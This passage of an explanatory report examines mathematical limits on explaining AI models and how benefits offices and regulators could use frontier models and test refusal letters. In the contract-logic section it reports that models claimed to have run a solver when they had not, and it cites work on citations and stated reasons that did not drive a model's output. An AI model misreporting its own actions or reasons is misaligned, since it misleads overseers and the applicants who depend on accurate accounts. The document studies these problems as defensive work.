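Better tools could shorten the work of a full trace, but some limits on explanation would remain with any tool. Bilodeau and colleagues proved one such limit for methods like SHAP. Two later papers try to set limits for every kind of explanation, including kinds not yet invented. Shrisha Rao (2025) suggests in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that some regulatory proposals "implicitly demand mathematically impossible standards". Suzuki and Wang (2026) conclude in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that lawmakers should assume explanations will never be completely faithful. Both papers rely on the same measure of complexity.

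### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of something is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A text that repeats "01" a million times has very low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. A random text of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, since it has no pattern to exploit. The complexity of a decision rule is the length of the shortest program that gives the same output as the rule for every input. A few lines of code could implement the hardship grant's points table.

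The choice of programming language makes little difference to Kolmogorov complexity. For any two languages, there is a program that translates between them, so switching changes the complexity by no more than that program's length. More seriously, no procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Finding a short program shows that the complexity is no greater than that program's length, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

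### Rao's complexity gap

Rao treats an explanation as a second rule g that stands in for the model f, as a points table might stand in for a neural network. If k is the greatest complexity that a reader can cope with, the explanation error is:

ε_f(k) = the smallest error of any g whose complexity is at most k

Allowing more complexity can only reduce this error, which reaches zero once k equals the complexity of the model itself. Under Rao's complexity gap theorem, any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. If an explanation g matched the model f on every input, the program for g would also compute f, which is impossible because that program is shorter than the shortest one that computes f.

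Rao's feasibility condition starts from the error instead. Let κ_f(δ) be the lowest complexity at which an explanation can keep its error down to δ. If a law requires an error of at most δ and a complexity of at most k, nobody can comply when k is less than κ_f(δ). Suppose an explanation needs at least 50,000 bits to imitate a model with 1% error, and the regulator accepts only explanations that fit on a page. A page holds about 3,000 characters, or 21,000 bits at 7 bits each, so no one-page explanation can get the error down to 1%. The regulator would have to accept longer explanations or more error, or insist on a simpler model.

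Nobody could do this calculation for a large neural network, because κ_f(δ) depends on Kolmogorov complexity. A provider can prove that a requirement is feasible by producing an explanation that meets it, but it usually can't prove that no such explanation exists. Rao recommends checking feasibility before imposing a requirement, and offers practical substitutes for the true complexity, such as the number of weights. But the number of weights only sets an upper limit on complexity, since a network with a billion weights might have learned nothing more than the points table. A company that tells a regulator its model is mathematically impossible to explain would therefore struggle to prove it.

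### Worst-case and average error

How much the complexity gap matters depends on how one measures error. Worst-case error is the largest disagreement between the explanation and the model on any possible input. Average error weights each disagreement by how often the input occurs. Rao's general lower bound concerns worst-case error, which for a yes-or-no rule reaches its maximum of 1 if the explanation and the model disagree on even one possible input.

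Suppose a model applies the points table to every file except one, which contains a million random characters. The table would approve that file, but the model refuses it. Any program for the model must encode those characters, which takes about seven million bits, while the table needs only a few lines. The complexity gap is enormous, and the table's worst-case error is 1. But nobody will ever submit that file, so the table matches the model for every real applicant and its average error is practically zero.

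Rao's lower bound also doesn't grow with the gap. It equals the smallest possible distance between a correct output and an incorrect one, however complex the model is. If the output is a continuous score, that distance shrinks to zero.

This weakens Theorem 4.6, Rao's main result for lawmakers, which holds that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. The proof relies on the error becoming non-negligible as the gap grows, which the lower bound doesn't establish. For yes-or-no decisions, the three aims do conflict if "negligible" means the explanation must be right about every conceivable file. If it means being right about 99% of applicants, the theorem doesn't settle whether a framework could achieve all three.

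Some models would be hard to explain even on average. Rao imagines a rule that decides every combination of yes-or-no facts by tossing a coin. With 20 facts, there are 1,048,576 combinations. Rao proves that any explanation of up to about 189,000 bits (27,000 characters, or 18% of the length of the full list of results) will almost certainly be wrong about at least a quarter of the combinations. Rao states that this holds for any explanation even slightly shorter than the full list, but the proof does not cover those longer explanations. A model that learned from past cases is unlikely to be this random, because it is useful only when similar applicants tend to get similar results.

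Explanations can also become too large as the number of inputs grows. If an explanation divides each input into ten ranges and states the result for every combination, 3 inputs need 1,000 entries and 20 inputs need 10²⁰. Rao calls this exponential growth intrinsic to the problem, but the supporting lower bound grows only linearly with the number of inputs. Some smooth functions do need enormous tables, but a weighted sum of 20 inputs, which is also smooth, needs only 20 weights. Rao also shows that the difficulty depends more on how real data vary than on the number of inputs. If 1,000 inputs vary in only ten independent ways, the difficulty grows as if there were ten inputs.

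*A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) studies average error directly. It proves that there are only three possibilities for how well a decision tree built from a given set of simple questions can imitate a yes-or-no rule. One example of such a rule is a model that approves everyone inside a circle on a chart of income against rent.

- If the tree may ask only about income, some errors will remain however many questions it asks.
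- If each question may draw any straight line across the chart, the tree can come as close to the circle as anyone likes. But it may need more and more questions as applicants crowd towards the edge, with no upper limit.
- If no applicants fall within a narrow band around the edge, one tree of fixed depth is right about all of them, wherever else on the chart they are.

The third possibility is encouraging because it means some rules have a tree of fixed depth for any population and any level of accuracy. Bressan and colleagues do not address how to find that tree, and it could still be too deep for a person to follow. But their result shows why how often a simple explanation is right depends on the shape of the model's rule and the questions the explanation may use, as well as on the model's complexity.

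### Whether the mathematics favours tiers

Rao's Theorem 4.8 appears to give a mathematical reason for sorting AI systems into tiers. Under the theorem, the best regulation permits less explanation error for riskier applications.

The proof starts by stating that riskier applications "require stricter error guarantees", so it assumes most of what it is meant to prove. Rao also doesn't define a cost or benefit that would make one framework better than another. The proof then sets each tier's error limit to the lowest value possible within the complexity that tier allows. If the same model recommends films and assesses grants, and people can cope with equally long explanations of both, the formula gives both tiers the same limit. The limit falls as risk rises only if the higher tier allows longer explanations.

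There are good reasons to demand more accurate explanations for grant decisions than for film recommendations, since a false reason for refusing a grant can lead someone to file a pointless appeal. Those reasons rest on a judgment about harm, which the mathematics does not inform. Rao's definitions do show, however, that a legislature that lowers the permitted error in its top tier may also have to allow longer explanations there or exclude the most complex models.

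### Suzuki and Wang's inequality

Suzuki and Wang consider models whose outputs are partly random, such as language models. They count an explanation as completely faithful only if a fixed program can calculate from it, to any precision, the model's probability for every possible output.

Their inequality also uses the model's surprise at the right output, which they call logarithmic perplexity. If Q(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to output y for input x, the surprise is −log₂ Q(y | x). It is 0 bits if the model is certain of the right output, 1 bit if it gives that output a probability of one half, and 3 bits for one eighth. A good model has low surprise. In bits, the inequality is:

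−log₂ Q(y | x) + ℓ + 2 log₂(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y | x) + c

Here ℓ is the length of the explanation and c is a constant. C(y | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y from x.

The proof uses the explanation as part of such a program. Anyone who has the input and a completely faithful explanation can calculate the model's probabilities, then use a standard coding method that gives likelier outputs shorter codes. An output with a probability of one eighth, for example, gets a code of about 3 bits, plus a small fixed amount. The explanation, the code and a fixed decoder together produce the output, so their combined length can't be less than the length of the shortest program that produces it.

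Suppose the right output has a complexity of 10,000 bits given the input, and the model's surprise is 3,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, the explanation must supply about 7,000 bits. At 7 bits per character, that is about 1,000 characters, and the logarithmic term reduces it by only three or four characters. Suzuki and Wang infer that a model that performs well in a complex environment can't have an explanation that is both short and completely faithful.

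The constant is negative, so it weakens the bound, and Suzuki and Wang don't estimate its size. Part of it is the length of the program that interprets the explanation. A program that encodes English and benefits law would be much longer than one that encodes neither, but it could interpret a much shorter explanation. Background knowledge also lets a caseworker understand a two-line reason that would mean nothing to someone without it.

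### When complexity exceeds surprise

The inequality restricts the explanation only if the output's complexity is greater than the model's surprise. Suppose the correct output is a record of 10,000 coin tosses. Its complexity is about 10,000 bits, but even a perfect model can only give each toss a probability of one half, so its surprise is also 10,000 bits. The inequality therefore holds even if the explanation is empty.

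Suzuki and Wang's Proposition 7 proves that the gap between surprise and complexity can be arbitrarily large. In their example, the right output is always the same long text with no pattern. A model can learn to predict it with certainty, so its surprise is zero, but the complexity is roughly the length of the text. The explanation therefore has to contain the whole text in some form. Much the same would happen if a user asked a model to recite a long statute that it had memorised.

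This proves that large gaps exist, but not that they are common in the work people give to language models. Suzuki and Wang accept that measuring the complexity of a real environment is practically impossible, so they rely on the history of the field instead. Nobody managed to generate good text before large language models, so they suppose that no short program can do it. This hypothesis is unproven but plausible, because good text draws on a vast number of facts about words and the world.

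Suzuki and Wang acknowledge that a model's weights and code are a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour, though one far too long to read. Nobody knows how much shorter an equivalent description could be.

### A decision with two possible outputs

Suzuki and Wang do not discuss binary decisions, so the following derivation goes beyond their paper. The hardship grant has two possible outputs, "grant" and "refuse". A program of about 100 bits can print "refuse" whatever the file contains, so the complexity of that output is at most about 100 bits. The unknown constant could easily cancel this, so the inequality hardly restricts the length of an explanation for one such decision.

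It doesn't guarantee a useful explanation either. When a model has only two outputs, one number gives both probabilities. "The model refuses this file 93% of the time" would be completely faithful by Suzuki and Wang's definition if the figure were exact, but the woman wouldn't learn from it why the model refuses the file.

The limit can apply again if the explanation has to cover more than one output. Suppose an office wants an account of how the model decides 10,000 files, and the shortest program that produces all the right decisions from those files takes 5,000 bits. If the model gives each right decision a probability of 99%, its total surprise is about 145 bits, so the account needs at least about 4,800 bits, or roughly 700 characters. That would still fit on a page, although it might be compressed code that nobody could read. If the right decisions follow the points table, the account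 can be as short as the table.

The limit can also apply again if the explanation must cover how the model reached its output. Suzuki and Wang point out that their inequality still holds if the network's internal values are counted as part of the output. Those values could have very high complexity even when the visible output is one word. A complete account of the computation behind a single refusal could therefore be far too long to read.

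If what a frontier model has learned has no short description, these results rule out a short and complete account of the model. They still allow a true but partial reason for a single refusal. Suzuki and Wang advise lawmakers to assume that explanations will "continue to be unfaithful", but an explanation can be incomplete without being false. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) goes further than Rao, arguing that the valuable part of a model is exactly the part nobody can explain. Rao's theorem doesn't support this, because it shows only that a simpler explanation must fail somewhere, not that it fails where the model is most useful. Even that paper accepts that partial, local explanations have value.

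### Partial reasons with a guarantee

*Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) defines a partial reason precisely. It is the simplest set of facts about an applicant that makes the model very likely to behave the same way when the other facts vary as they do among real applicants.

Under the points table, the woman gets 15 points for her 640 euros and 10 for her one child. Arrears can add at most 20, for a total of 45, but a grant requires 50. Her money and her one child therefore guarantee a refusal whatever her arrears, though neither fact would be enough alone. To test such a reason, an office with an opaque model could keep those two facts fixed, take the others from real applicants, and rerun the model. If the model refused 98% of these mixed files, the reason would have an error rate of 2%.

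A set of facts that logically guarantees a model's output may be hard to find or too long to use. *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (2024) notes that even the smallest such set may be too large for people to understand, so it limits the number of facts and looks for the set with the lowest error rate. This search is NP-hard even when the model is a decision tree, so no known method is fast in every case. *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations* (Blanc, Lange and Tan, 2021) presents an efficient method for finding a small set that "essentially" determines the output. The method needs only the ability to run the model, and it can work even when a decision tree that imitated the whole model would be impossibly large.

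A refusal can also have several sufficient reasons, as with the home-repair grant when either defect alone causes a refusal. The office could report only one of them and still be truthful. Nor can the applicant tell from one letter whether the stated reason is true. According to AlgorithmWatch's *“Explainable AI” doesn’t work for online services*, Erwan Le Merrer and Gilles Trédan proved that nobody can remotely verify one explanation on its own.

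Rao also argues that local explanations can be far shorter than global ones. If a model's score changes smoothly, it barely changes within a small enough neighbourhood of the woman's file, so one number describes the score there. This is correct but not very helpful, because she would learn only that people almost identical to her got almost the same score. For larger neighbourhoods, Rao's proof uses a program that looks up the model's score in each part of the neighbourhood, but the proof doesn't count the bits needed to store those scores.

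### Rao's three policy routes

Rao derives three possible policies from the conflict in Theorem 4.6, each of which gives up one of the three aims. The policies are useful even though the theorem proves less than Rao claims, because a law that requires all three aims without limits may be impossible to satisfy.

A legislature could restrict capability by allowing only models simple enough to explain in full. France comes close to this by barring public bodies from fully automating a decision unless they can explain in detail how the algorithm handled the case. The restriction sacrifices little capability if eligibility follows written criteria, as it does for the hardship grant, but more if the system has to interpret letters and notes.

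A legislature could instead allow some error in explanations and set a limit for each context. Suppose an office explains its model with a simplified rule that gives the same result for 97% of applicants. Among 10,000 applicants, the rule and the model would give different results for 300, who might mostly be people with unusual family circumstances. The office could find them by running both on every file. For the other 9,700, the rule could still give the wrong reason for the right result. This approach also fits poorly with the GDPR, which requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied to the person, with no exception for a 3% error rate.

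The remaining option is to relax readability and accept that people cannot understand the full account. Rao suggests developing other notions of interpretability that work better for complex models. For example, the office could keep a long technical record for experts or software to examine. That could help a court or regulator, but the woman would still need reasons she can follow.

Rao also proposes that laws set different requirements for different purposes. The woman's explanation would have to fit in a letter and be accurate only about her file and similar ones. An auditor looking for discrimination would need an account of how the model treats all applicants, but could spend weeks reading it.

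## Building a decision system around a frontier model

An office that rents a frontier model can't simplify the model, but it can choose how much of the decision to leave to it. The office could let the model decide the hardship grant by itself or use it only to read the woman's bank letters. Depending on that choice, the office may be able to explain almost none of the decision to refuse her or nearly all of it.

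### Four designs for the same application

| Design | What goes in | What comes out | What the office can explain | What stays opaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model decides alone | Her file and the office's instructions | A decision with written reasoning | Which data and instructions the model received | How the model got from the file to the decision |
| The model drafts, an official decides | The same | A draft letter, then the official's decision | The official's own reasons, if she formed any | How the model reached its draft, and how far the draft swayed her |
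| The model cites sources | Her file, plus rules and documents that search software retrieves | A recommendation with citations | What the cited passages say | Whether the model relied on them |
| The model extracts facts, a readable rule decides | Her file and a list of facts to find | The facts, her points and the decision | Every step from the facts to the decision | How the model read each fact |

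If the model decides alone, the office can explain a refusal only by rerunning the model on altered files or by relying on the model's written reasoning, and both methods leave gaps. The office also depends on the model to apply the rules correctly. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on rules with nested exceptions, such as "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". Their company, Aethis, is deploying its own rule engine, so it has an interest in the results.

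In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 answered 61 of 68 scenarios correctly under an invented law on certifying spacecraft. All seven mistakes were wrongful refusals. The researchers ran each of those seven scenarios ten more times and never got a correct answer, so a model that gives the same answer every time may still be wrong. When they revised the instructions to reduce wrongful refusals, the number fell to four, but the model now approved 20 cases it should have refused.

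### Whether officials check the drafts

An official who uses a model's draft to help her decide can give her own reasons in the refusal letter. But if she approves the draft without checking it, the letter contains reasons the model generated, under her name.

The closest evidence comes from a randomised trial in Colorado's unemployment benefits system, reported in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026). In alternate weeks, eight officials who decide claims had access to a model that drafted follow-up questions for claimants and employers. They used its draft unedited 22% of the time and discarded it almost entirely 1% of the time. Reviewers who didn't know where each version came from preferred the edited questions to the model's own, so the officials were doing more than approving drafts.

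All eight officials found the tool useful, but it saved them only four seconds per case on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also didn't measurably improve the quality of their questions. The conditions were good for careful work, because the cases were old and the officials had no backlog to clear. They were also editing questions, which is easier to do with an open mind than deciding whether to overturn a finished refusal.

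Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues report less reassuring results in *LLMs in social services* (2026). They gave 125 caseworkers 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food aid. The caseworkers worked for Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply, so they didn't decide applications. Those who had no help got 49% right. Others saw suggestions that appeared to come from a chatbot, though the researchers had chosen in advance which would be wrong.

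Caseworkers who received chatbot suggestions that were at least 96% accurate answered 76% of questions correctly. A wrong suggestion on an easy question cut accuracy by about two-thirds, even though most caseworkers could answer such questions unaided. On hard questions, caseworkers got only 65% right even when every suggestion was correct. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its real accuracy. They therefore followed some bad advice and rejected some good advice, without being able to tell which was which.

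Officials don't always defer to software. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) found in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores* that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match a score. They justified this by saying that the algorithm relied too heavily on historical data and lacked context. A bare score may be easier to dismiss than a well-written letter, and these caseworkers also had information about the families that the software lacked.

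Officials probably review a draft best when they know the case well and have time to think about it. Time may be scarce, according to an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture, which runs the national food-aid programme (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

An office can measure how well its staff review drafts by recording how long they spend on each one and what they change, and by giving them practice files with deliberate mistakes in the drafts. If staff approve most of the mistakes, the decisions are in effect fully automated.

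### Whether the citations support the answer

An office could have the model cite its sources. Search software would find relevant passages in the office's rules and the woman's documents, and the model would recommend a refusal with a reference for each claim. A caseworker could then check the passage on the income limit.

That check is necessary because citations can be wrong. In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang examined four AI search engines and found that only 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to, and only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations. In 2024, some of the researchers behind the Colorado trial tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents. Between 17% and 33% of the answers were false or cited a source that didn't support them. Those systems are now old and current ones may do better, but an office should measure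 their error rate on its own rules before relying on them.

A citation can also support a claim without having influenced the model. Wallat and colleagues found in 2024 that this could be true of up to 57% of citations in their experiment. In these cases, the model already had an answer from its training and attached a passage that matched it. In the grant case, the refusal might correctly cite the income rule and a bank letter even though the caseworker's note tipped the model towards refusing, and checking the citations would not reveal this.

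Citations therefore show whether the rules permit a refusal more reliably than they show what caused it. That still helps the woman, because she can challenge a refusal that the cited rule doesn't support. Gosciak and colleagues suggest quoting policy documents word for word so that caseworkers can verify answers, and are studying whether this improves accuracy. They also point to earlier work in which citations increased people's trust in the answers. That added trust would be harmful if readers didn't open the sources.

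### Letting a readable rule decide

An office can go further and stop asking the model for a recommendation. It gives the model a list of facts to find, and the model returns 640 euros left after rent, one child and documented arrears, each with the sentence it came from. Ordinary software then applies the points table, gets 45 points and refuses the grant.

The caseworker's note can now affect the result only by changing one of the listed facts. If it leads the model to record that the woman has no documented arrears, she will see that entry and can send proof. A prejudice about her religion or writing style could still distort how the model reads her file, but it would have to show up as an incorrect entry. When the model decides alone, the same prejudice could change the result without leaving a visible error.

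Small error rates add up, though. Suppose the rule needs twelve facts, the model gets each one right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent:

0.99¹² ≈ 0.886

All twelve facts are right in about 89% of files, so roughly 1,140 of 10,000 applications would contain at least one mistake. Many of these mistakes wouldn't matter; for example, reading 640 euros as 650 gives the same points. But missing the arrears would take 20 points off an applicant's score.

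The errors may not be independent. A badly scanned letter could spoil several facts at once, which would concentrate the errors in fewer files. With the same 1% error rate per fact, the share of files with an error could range from 1%, if every fact in the affected files were wrong, to 12%, if no file had more than one error.

Before it decides, the office should therefore show applicants the extracted facts and let them correct any errors. If applicants caught 80% of the errors, the error rate per fact would fall to 0.2%, and about 98% of files would have no errors. Applicants have little reason to report mistakes in their favour, so the office would also have to check some files itself.

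This design works less well when a "fact" is really a judgement. If the rule gives points for "exceptional hardship" and the model fills in yes or no, most of the decision has moved back into the opaque step. The office could divide the term into facts that people can check, such as an eviction notice or a recent job loss, or leave the judgement to an official.

### Trials of models combined with coded rules

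Researchers have tested this design mainly on tax law. The SARA dataset contains nine simplified sections of the US tax code and short invented cases. Its creators translated the law by hand into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules.

In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested GPT-5 on 100 cases that ask how much tax someone owes. GPT-5 alone got 76 right and 24 wrong. In another setup, GPT-5 saw five similar cases as examples and only translated the facts into code, and a coded version of the law calculated the tax. This system got 86 right and 9 wrong. It gave no answer in the other five, which an office could pass to an official.

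Requiring agreement between two methods makes the system more cautious. When Jurayj and colleagues accepted an answer from GPT-4.1 only if its own calculation matched the result from the coded law, they got 47 right answers and no wrong ones, and left 53 cases for a person. They also point out that anyone can inspect the program afterwards and be certain that it produced the answer, which written reasoning does not guarantee.

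However, models may have seen these cases in training. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, found signs of this and created new versions by changing the numbers in the cases and the law. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5's answers that were correct.

| Task | Model alone | Model translates facts, coded law decides |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the tax, original version | 80 | 83 |
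| Calculate the tax, new cases and law | 74 | 89 |
| Yes-or-no questions with numbers, original version | 98 | 95 |
| Yes-or-no questions with numbers, new cases and law | 73 | 95 |
| Yes-or-no questions without numbers, original version | 90 | 81 |

The coded law handled new numbers much better. But part of the model's drop from 98% to 73% may have come from the false amounts in the new questions, which were within about 5% of the true ones, so a rough calculation was no longer enough. On questions without numbers, such as whether someone counts as a dependant, the model did better alone. Translating a description of family life into fixed categories can lose information that the model would otherwise use.

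GPT-5 is no longer close to the frontier, and newer models should extract facts more accurately. But the cases in SARA are a few clean sentences long, while a real benefits file might contain 3,000 words of letters and notes. These trials support using the design for rules with clear criteria and arithmetic, but they don't establish an error rate for benefits offices.

The office also needs someone to write the coded rules. When GPT-5 had to translate both the law and the facts in Jurayj and colleagues' experiment, it got only 53 of the 100 cases right, with 13 wrong and 34 unanswered. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five models translate contract clauses into logic. For all five, a logic solver run on the model's translation was less accurate than the model reasoning about the same translation. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the solver was 74.5% accurate and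 the model 83.0%.

One reason is that legal texts leave much unstated. A solver won't conclude that information "in any form" includes spoken information unless someone has written that down as a rule, whereas a model infers it without the rule. The models also sometimes reported a result as if they had run the solver when they hadn't. An office should therefore run its rule in ordinary software and use that output as the decision, rather than ask the model to apply the rule and report the result.

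Checking the code can make up for much of this. Han, Takashima and Wei (2026), in *Law And Order*, had a model turn tax forms into programs. Software compared the results cell by cell with tax returns prepared by people, and the model then repaired the errors. The best model alone was 66% accurate, but the repaired programs were completely accurate on 51 returns held back for testing.

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* describes 2024 experiments that used AI models to turn food-aid and Medicaid rules in seven US states into code. The models could help write the code but needed human oversight wherever the policy was complex. That oversight is reasonable because officials have to check a rule only when it changes, whereas they would have to check every decision a model made.

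### The office owes the explanation, but the provider holds the evidence

The woman asks the office for her explanation under the GDPR and, where it applies, Article 86 of the AI Act. But if the office rents its model, the provider has the weights and the results of its own tests. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (2026) that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the prompt or the documents the software retrieved.

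Four articles of the AI Act deal with this split, and all four take effect for benefit systems in December 2027.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace how the system operated. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. A benefits system could arguably comply without logging every prompt, so the office should specify which records it needs when it buys or builds the system.

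Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and how to interpret its output. The instructions must also describe any features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable", so a provider whose system has no such features can leave this out.

Under Article 25, an office becomes the provider if it gives a general-purpose system a high-risk use, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. The office then has to write the instructions that it would otherwise have received. The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. An office that builds its own system could use this agreement to ask for test results and advance notice of model changes, though a local benefits office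 has little bargaining power with a frontier developer.

**Article 26** requires deployers to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and make sure any input data they control is relevant. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months. CK's dispute over a phone contract lasted years, so a careful office would keep its records until the time for an appeal has passed. But Teichmann (2026) notes in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that such logs raise data protection questions because they can contain personal data. The office therefore also needs a date for deleting them.

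The separate duties for general-purpose models don't close the gap. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* reproduces the Annex XII list of what a model's provider must tell companies that build on it. The list includes the model's architecture, number of parameters, licence, maximum input size and information about the training data, but no test results. To find out how often the model misreads a bank letter, an office would have to run it on old files whose contents it has already checked.

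The GDPR offers some help in the meantime. *Transparency towards Stakeholders* explains that a developer that processes personal data on an office's behalf must help the office respond to people who exercise their rights. The office could specify in its contract which records the developer must keep and how quickly it must hand them over.

### What an office can record through an interface

Most offices would use a frontier model through an interface that sends text to the provider's computers and returns the model's answer. This limits what the offices can record.

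| The office can record | The office can't record |
|---|---|
| The model name and version that the provider reports | Whether the provider has changed the model behind that name |
| Its own instructions and settings, and the file it sent | Instructions or filters that the provider adds without disclosing them |
| The rules and documents that its search software retrieved | Which of them influenced the output |
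| The output and any summary of the reasoning | The network's internal calculations, or reasoning that the provider hides |
| The official's edits and final decision | How far the draft influenced the official |

Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score on a set of insurance questions rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and no new version number. A rerun in April might therefore not have reproduced a mistake from March. An office can ask for a fixed version where the provider offers one, although providers eventually withdraw old models.

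Suppose the woman appeals 14 months after her refusal, and the provider has since withdrawn the model. If the office let the model make the whole decision, it can no longer test what would have changed the result. If it used the model only to extract facts and then applied the points table, it can still produce those facts and that version of the table for a judge to check. If the model got a fact wrong, the office can correct the entry and recalculate her points.

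## Checking an explanation, and what can replace one

A judge can check a refusal based on a points table by adding up the points. If an opaque model refused the application, the judge has only a letter stating a reason, and a false reason can be as convincing as a true one. But a court or regulator can order the office to rerun the model on altered versions of the application, which shows whether the stated reason affected the decision.

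### Removing the stated reason

Suppose a regulator doubts the refusal letters for the home-repair grant, which counts arrears against applicants. Many of the letters cite arrears, and the regulator wants to know whether arrears really led to those refusals. It could find out in four steps:

1. Choose 200 refusals at random from those whose letters cite arrears.
2. Run the 200 files again unchanged, on the same version of the model and with the same instructions.
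3. Copy each file and remove the arrears from the copy, including any mention in the caseworker's note or the landlord's letters.
4. Run the altered copies and count how many refusals become grants.

Suppose 120 of the 200 do. Then the arrears made the difference in most cases, and those letters were right to cite them. They may still have left something out, since the refusal might have required both the arrears and a missing document. Because the 200 letters are a sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 67%.

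*Vision* (2026), a proposal for making AI agents more robust and interpretable, expresses this kind of test as a formula:

Δ = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖

Here x is the original file, x′ is the altered copy, and f is the model's output. If a refusal counts as 1 and a grant as 0, Δ is 120 ÷ 200, or 0.6. *Vision* treats an explanation as unfaithful if Δ stays small when the stated factor changes a lot. For the 80 refusals that didn't change, Δ is zero, but that doesn't prove that all 80 letters were false.

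### The 80 refusals that did not change

Some of the 80 letters may be false. The model might have refused those applicants because of the tone of a note, and cited arrears in the letter because that sounded reasonable. But the letters could also be true. The arrears and a missing document may each have been enough for a refusal, so removing only the arrears would not change the decision. Or the editing may have failed, because a mention of the debt remained or the altered file no longer looked like a real one.

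A second test can separate some of these cases. *Large Language Models as Explainable Cyberattack Detectors for Energy Industrial Control Systems* (2026) checks explanations by removing the evidence that an explanation cites, and then by keeping only that evidence. A benefits file containing only arrears would look very odd, so the regulator could instead add each applicant's arrears to the file of someone the model had approved.

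Suppose this produces refusals in 50 of the 80 cases. Arrears alone are enough for a refusal in those cases, so the test supports those letters as well. In the other 30, the arrears were neither necessary nor sufficient. The regulator should question the office about these first, but even these letters could be honest. If any two of three defects lead to a refusal and an applicant has all three, removing the arrears leaves two defects, which is still enough for a refusal, but the arrears alone are not enough. Removing the defects in pairs would reveal this.

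Different tests can therefore produce different results for the same letter. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) addresses this problem. A regulator, or an office that wants to use the tests in its own defense, would do well to choose them before seeing any results.

### Repeat runs and a comparison group

A language model can give different answers for the same file. Suppose 12 of the 200 unchanged files became grants in step 2. Then removing the arrears raised the share of grants from 6% to 60%, so the arrears account for about 54 percentage points, not 60.

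It is better to run each version of each file ten times, because a change from ten refusals to none is clear evidence, while a change from six to four could easily be chance. The repeat runs also measure consistency. If the model refuses the same file six times in ten, no fact in the file can explain why the applicant got a refusal rather than an approval, and she has a good argument for a new decision.

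The regulator also needs a comparison group of 200 refusals where the file contains arrears but the letter doesn't mention them. If removing the arrears turns only 5% of these into grants, then whether a letter mentions arrears is a good indicator of whether they affected the decision. If it turns 60% into grants, the mention tells the regulator nothing, because that is the same rate as in the first group, where 120 of 200 letters passed the test.

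Checking only the reasons that letters cite has another drawback. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) describes a game in which a language model answers a question and then reports how much each factor influenced its answer. In the paper's hiring example, the factors are the candidate's identity, lateness and experience, the job's requirements, and the wording of the question. A verifier changes some of the factors and checks whether the answer flips. The paper examines when honesty remains the best strategy if the report affects what the verifier checks.

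An office faces the same temptation if the regulator tests only cited reasons, because it can avoid an awkward test by never citing religion. The regulator can remove that temptation by testing some factors at random, whether or not the letters cite them.

Counterfactuals need a different safeguard, because an office can choose a convenient one from many that are true. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) defines cherry-picking relative to a procedure fixed independently of the result, including the search method and the rule for ranking candidates. If the office had to register its procedure in advance, a regulator could repeat the search and check whether the letter reported the top-ranked change.

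An office could also run such tests itself before it sends a letter. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) tried this with language models that sort money-laundering alerts. Once the system checked the changes the models proposed, the share that flipped the decision rose from 41% to 58%, so about four in ten still failed. A score for faithfulness when evidence was removed rose from 0.57 to 0.76.

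### Who could run each test

| Test | What it needs | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the letter with the file | The letter and the file | Applicant |
| Rerun a file unchanged | The same model version, instructions and settings | Office, or a court through it |
| Remove the stated reason | The same, plus permission to run altered files | Office, or a court through it |
| Compare letters that do and don't cite the reason | Hundreds of files and letters as well | Office or regulator |
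| Suppress a concept inside the network | The model's weights | Developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Compare results between groups | Decisions and applicants' characteristics, but no access to the model | Office or regulator |

Running both versions of 200 files ten times each takes 4,000 runs, and the comparison group needs another 4,000. Computers can do these quickly, but removing every trace of arrears from 400 files and checking that each one still makes sense is slow.

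An applicant can't do any of this alone, though she can ask the office to rerun her own file. The procedure for disputed trade secrets could put the necessary records before a court. But nobody can repeat the decision once the provider has withdrawn the model. A regulator that wants to use these tests therefore has to act early or require offices to run them routinely.

### The Uber fine and other enforcement

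Courts and regulators have mostly dealt with more basic failures than false explanations. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, summarizes the authority's findings in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

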